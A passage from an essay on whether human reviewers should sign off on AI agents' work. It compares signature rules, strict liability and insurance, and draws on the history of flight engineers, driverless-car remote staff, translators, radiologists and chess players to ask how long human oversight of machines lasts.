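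Defenders of signature requirements can reply that a person who may lose a licence has a strong reason to check the work and to refuse to sign it. Refusing also matters more when the work can't go ahead without a signature. A lawyer who won't sign a brief stops it from reaching the court, but if a reviewer's signature isn't required, the manager may ask somebody else.

This reply works only if the signatory has the time and information to find the error. At the invented firm, a personal penalty might persuade a reviewer to use all 15 minutes, but the reviewer still wouldn't know how finance wants gift cards rounded. Penalizing missed errors but not needless objections will also push signatories to reject more work that is sound. Anyone asked to sign for agents' work should therefore want a written limit on volume, access to the original request and a right to refuse without losing pay. A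 firm that won't agree to these terms is probably hiring the reviewer to take the blame for errors.

### Whether insurance could replace the signature

If the law aims only to compensate victims, it doesn't need a human reviewer to sign off on an AI agent's work. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes whether or not anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by treating software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Victims must still show that the product was defective. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, such as a refund that was a cent short, which would require a different claim.

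Strict liability would restore some of the invented firm's reasons to check, because the firm could no longer leave most of the cost of each error to its customers. But the firm could also reduce what it owes by using better tests or an AI reviewer, so strict liability encourages checking without protecting the human reviewer's job. A signature rule keeps a person in that job even where a cheaper check works better.

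Insurance has a similar effect if the premium depends on whether the firm checks the work. Suppose the firm's errors cost $20,000 a day without review and $8,000 with it. If an insurer charged those amounts, the firm would save $12,000 in premiums by spending $4,500 on reviewers. If the insurer charged a flat $14,000 because it couldn't tell which firms checked carefully, the firm could dismiss its reviewers and save $4,500, at least until the insurer noticed the increase in claims.

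Insurers don't yet have much to base an AI premium on. Doctronic claims to have the first AI malpractice policy of its kind. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, points out that courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. With so few past claims to study, an insurer could learn more from the share of planted errors that a firm's reviewers catch.

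Insurance could most easily replace the reviewer's signature for losses like wrong refunds, which are frequent enough for an insurer to price and can be put right with money. It is a much worse substitute when an agent is about to delete a production database or renew a medicine that interacts dangerously with another. An insurer pays only after the harm, so the firm still needs a person or an automatic check that can stop the action first.

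## What became of earlier jobs overseeing machines

Laws, unions and a machine's own faults can all keep a person overseeing it for a time. Some oversight jobs are old enough to show how long that lasts. Airline crews, the staff who support driverless cars, translators, radiologists and chess players have all worked with machines that took over part of their task.

### Airliner cockpits

A long-haul airliner in the early 1950s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation equipment eliminated the radio operator and navigator jobs. The flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure, lasted longer. At many American airlines, junior pilots started as flight engineers, at lower pay than either pilot, before moving up to a pilot's seat.

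By around 1980, automatic systems could do much of that watching. In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new airliner, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The pilots' union wanted three, and only the promise that a presidential task force would review the decision averted a strike. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) also considered the planned Boeing 757 and 767. The task force concluded that safety did not require a third person on the DC-9-80, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

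Union pressure had kept a third crew member in the cockpit for years on aircraft that didn't need one. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that United Airlines received its first Boeing 737, an aircraft designed for two pilots, in 1968 but had to fly the model with three people until 1981, while other airlines flew it with two. United's third crew member probably made little difference to safety.

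The two pilots who remained are still well paid. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers at $226,600 in May 2024. But they spend much of each flight monitoring an autopilot, and in 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation was available. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. If reviewers of agents' work are similar, the main concern is their ability to diagnose problems, which writing a few functions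 by hand each week may not preserve.

### Why airlines still need the second pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the idea for the agency, using a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

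One reason is cross-checking. In a simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can cross-check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could cross-check all of them.

The pilot may also fall ill. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices this in about 90 seconds on average, and the sensors that might replace the colleague are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Waking the other pilot is a poor solution because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.

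A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covers whole flights with one pilot. It cites American accident data from the 1980s, in which pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights and the other pilot landed safely every time. There were 32 cases on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since cases where a charter pilot recovered in time may be missing from the accident data, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

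The researchers found that safety had not been demonstrated, which is weaker than finding that single-pilot operations were dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install. EASA nevertheless paused the research in June 2025, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025).

Much of the second pilot's job is to oversee the first pilot, not the machine, so the two-pilot crew is less secure than it looks. The companion report points out that an aircraft must be able to fly and land by itself if it is to survive the collapse of its only pilot. The remaining pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make any decisions that nobody had foreseen. An airline with such an aircraft might reasonably ask whether those decisions need someone on board.

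### Driverless cars

Companies testing driverless cars began with at least one safety driver in every car, ready to take the wheel. Bainbridge thought people could not do this task. In autumn 2017 Uber went from two staff per car to one. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

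Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in 2020. It replaced the drivers with remote staff who respond when a car contacts them about something ambiguous, but who don't watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one person for about 43 cars. The cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that a remote worker was on duty.

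The ratio of 43 cars per worker doesn't quite measure how many cars one person oversees at a time, because at any moment some cars are parked or charging and some workers are waiting for a request. If every car were on the road and every worker were busy, each car would need one minute of attention in every 43 minutes.

Waymo described how staff assist its cars in a reply to a Senate inquiry. The senator's office published it with the trucking company Aurora's reply in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Staff may check whether a car is clean or empty, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and it resolves most of its questions before anyone answers. A more senior team deals with collisions and the police, and can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at two miles an hour. When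 Waymo replied, the team had never done this outside training.

Even this limited authority can do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's staff have more power, since they can drive a car remotely at up to ten miles an hour.

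Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all seven refused to say. An earlier letter from his office shows why it matters what counts as stepping in. A former Waymo operator reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, whereas the company reported 21 "disengagements" for all of 2020. The two figures may be counts of different events.

Information about pay is just as scarce. About half of Waymo's remote staff work for contractors in the Philippines. Aurora employs its remote staff directly, on 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania. It offers them bonuses and shares, but Interiano does not give their salaries.

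The number of people per car will probably keep falling. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At one person for 43 cars, that fleet would need about 470 people on duty. The original 70 would be enough if requests per car fell by 85%, and Waymo says requests per mile have already fallen materially.

California considered setting a minimum ratio of remote workers to cars by law. The version of SB 1246 before the California Senate Judiciary Committee required at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars, or about 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000. An amendment loosened this to one for every five (California Legislature, *SB 1246*). The version analysed in July had no ratio (Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246*, 2026). The law enacted in September instead requires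 enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, and takes effect in July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

Planning for peak demand is sensible. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm that it was safe to cross. Answers came late, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Seventy people can cover 3,000 cars only if the cars don't all need help at once, and that is more likely to happen when they all run the same software.

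### Translation

Translators' work changed from translating texts to correcting machine translations, which the industry calls post-editing. No fixed number of people works with each machine, so the useful figure is how many words one person can handle.

Mirko Plitt and François Masselot compared correcting machine translations with translating from scratch at the software company Autodesk in *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (2010). Twelve translators worked 74% faster on average when they corrected machine output, and Autodesk's reviewers found fewer mistakes in the corrected texts, even though the translation system was far worse than today's.

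Translators did not necessarily gain from this. Agencies have often paid 50% to 70% of the normal rate per word for post-editing. Someone who translates 2,500 words a day at ten cents a word earns $250. At Autodesk's speed, the same person could correct 4,350 words and earn $261 at six cents a word or $218 at five. Even to earn that much, they would need to find 74% more words to correct. If the volume of work stayed the same, clients would need 43% fewer translators.

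The volume of machine-translated text grew, but translators never saw most of the added text. Google announced in 2016 that its free service translated more than 100 billion words a day. Correcting all of that at 4,350 words per person per day would have taken about 23 million people. Most of those words were in web pages and messages that no one would have paid to translate, so nobody decided to stop reviewing them.

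In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people used Google Translate more with regions where they used it less. They estimated that the service had prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. That number is uncertain because the regions may have differed in other ways. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had lowered their income. Translators who had lost work were probably more likely to respond, so these figures may be too high.

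Translators still check contracts, medical instructions and books, where a wrong word can be expensive or spoil the product. With other texts, the buyer often can't read one of the two languages, so can't tell a careful correction from a hasty one, which makes it hard for translators to charge more for care.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. She put radiologists' average income at $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. After inflation, the rise is roughly 9%. Hinton has since said his prediction was too broad and wrong about timing, but not about direction.

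Most radiology software was narrow. One product detected strokes and another detected lung nodules, so a hospital would have needed dozens to cover a radiologist's ordinary day, and someone still had to handle whatever none of them covered. Legal and insurance rules also favoured keeping a doctor. In a study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans.

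That division of time limits how much work even excellent software can save. If AI halved the time spent on images, it would remove 18% of the work. If demand for scans then grew by 5% a year, and the rest of the work grew with it, the workload would return to its earlier level in about four years. The 5% is an assumption, but demand for scans has grown for decades, partly because faster reading makes it practical to order more.

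Software has begun to read medical images without a doctor when the question is narrow. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist looking at the image. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself, but only those it classifies as normal, leaving the rest to a radiologist.

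In breast screening, the second reader may be the first role to go. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, software scored each scan and only the highest-risk ones went to two readers. This cut readings by 44% and found more cancers than ordinary double reading. Radiologists still read mammograms under this system, but they do about half as much reading for each woman screened.

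### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for over a decade such partnerships could beat a computer playing alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method of comparing the programs' suggestions and their knowledge of which positions each program handled badly.

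People could contribute because chess programs of that time made mistakes a person could recognise. A program might misjudge a blocked position in which nothing would happen for 30 moves. As the programs improved, those mistakes became rare. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, won 28 of 100 games against a leading program and drew the rest.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how little room this leaves. The standard formula for a player's expected share of the points is

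expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating difference ÷ 400))

The best chess programs have ratings around 3,600 and the best people around 2,850. The ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is loose, but a player rated 750 points lower would be expected to score about 1.3 out of 100 against the stronger one. Someone who overrules a program that strong will nearly always replace a better move with a worse one.

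The advantage of having a person work with a chess program faded gradually, with no clear end date. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. A person's judgement therefore seldom decides the result, although perfect play may lead to a draw anyway, in which case no person or program could improve on it.

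Advising a chess program was rarely a salaried job, and the prizes were small. Professional players still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play, whether or not those people can improve a computer's moves.

### What the cases have in common

| | People per machine | What they did | Pay | What changed the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Five, then three, then two | Flew, watched systems, checked each other | Still high | Automatic monitoring, once unions gave way |
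| Driverless cars | One or two per car, then one for about 43 | Watched the road, later answered questions | Mostly undisclosed | A long safety record and fewer questions |
| Translation | No fixed number | Translated, later corrected | Lower per word | Output good enough for most buyers |
| Radiology | One or two readers per scan, none for a few kinds | Read scans, advised doctors | Up since 2015 | Narrow software, offset by demand |
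| Chess | One or more, then none | Chose between programs' moves | Small prizes | Programs without visible weaknesses |

The history of these jobs supports only parts of a plausible theory that oversight lasts where failures are serious, visible and hard to specify in advance, and declines once people can measure a machine's reliability over millions of cases.

Flight engineers and safety drivers lost their jobs even though failures in the work they oversaw could be serious. A fuel problem on an airliner is as dangerous as it ever was, but a computer could take over watching the fuel gauge because that task is easy to specify. Pilots kept the decisions that nobody could write down beforehand, such as where to land with a sick passenger, a failing engine and bad weather ahead. Radiologists likewise lost the narrow questions first. Of the three conditions, being hard to specify seems to have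 mattered most.

High stakes did slow the change, because people demanded more evidence. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, that would take about 69 weeks. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

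Airlines can't build up a record like this for large jets with one pilot, because the rules don't let them fly passengers that way. The two-pilot rule is justified by this lack of evidence and also helps to prolong it. Driverless car companies avoided this problem by driving millions of miles with a safety driver, and then running a few cars at a time without one.

A crash brings investigators and new rules, which protect the overseer's job for a while. But crashes are also counted, and a good safety record eventually leads to the overseer's removal. Translation had no such investigations, and nobody compiled a record of mistranslations over millions of documents. Review still declined, because the mistakes did little harm or the buyer never saw them. So a firm may stop checking a machine after proving that it is reliable, or without ever finding out whether it is.

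These five cases don't show how often jobs overseeing machines survive. They are all famous and well documented, and such cases tend to be jobs that lasted long enough to be argued over. Including lift operators, who ran a machine for its passengers, would have made survival look less common. Even if the five had been a random sample and three had survived, the true survival rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Whether a job has survived is also a matter of judgement. Radiologists, for example, are thriving while their job slowly loses its simplest readings.

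### Where agents' work differs

Like a Waymo and unlike an airliner, an agent can usually stop and wait. A coding agent that pauses for an hour with a question about gift cards does no harm, so one person could answer questions from many agents. But this works only if the agent detects that it needs guidance, and the agent that wrote the refund fix did not.

Agents' outputs also vary much more than a car's journeys, so a good record on refund code is weak evidence that the same agent can draft a contract. Suppose the invented firm wants 95% confidence that its agents make a certain disastrous error in fewer than one output in 10,000. It needs about 30,000 outputs without that error, which takes 150 working days at 200 outputs a day. If the firm has to judge ten types of work separately, each type averages only 20 outputs a day, and the test takes 1,500 working days, or about six years.

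Few firms will use the same agent for six years, or even for 150 days. Waymo also updates its software, but it checks each release on the same task, driving, whereas a new model may fail at different kinds of work from the old one. Some errors are also found late. If a firm changes agents every four months and a rounding mistake is found only at the annual audit, the firm will learn how reliable the agent was after it has stopped using the agent.

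Companies that sell agents can count agents' mistakes much faster than any one customer can, because they see the work of many customers. In Claude Code, an automated check has already replaced human approval of single actions as the default, much as self-driving cars dropped the safety driver. Anthropic had enough data to justify the change, and no single customer did. A supplier can count deleted files and leaked passwords, which look much the same at every firm, but it cannot count how often an agent rounds gift cards differently from what one shop's finance department wanted.
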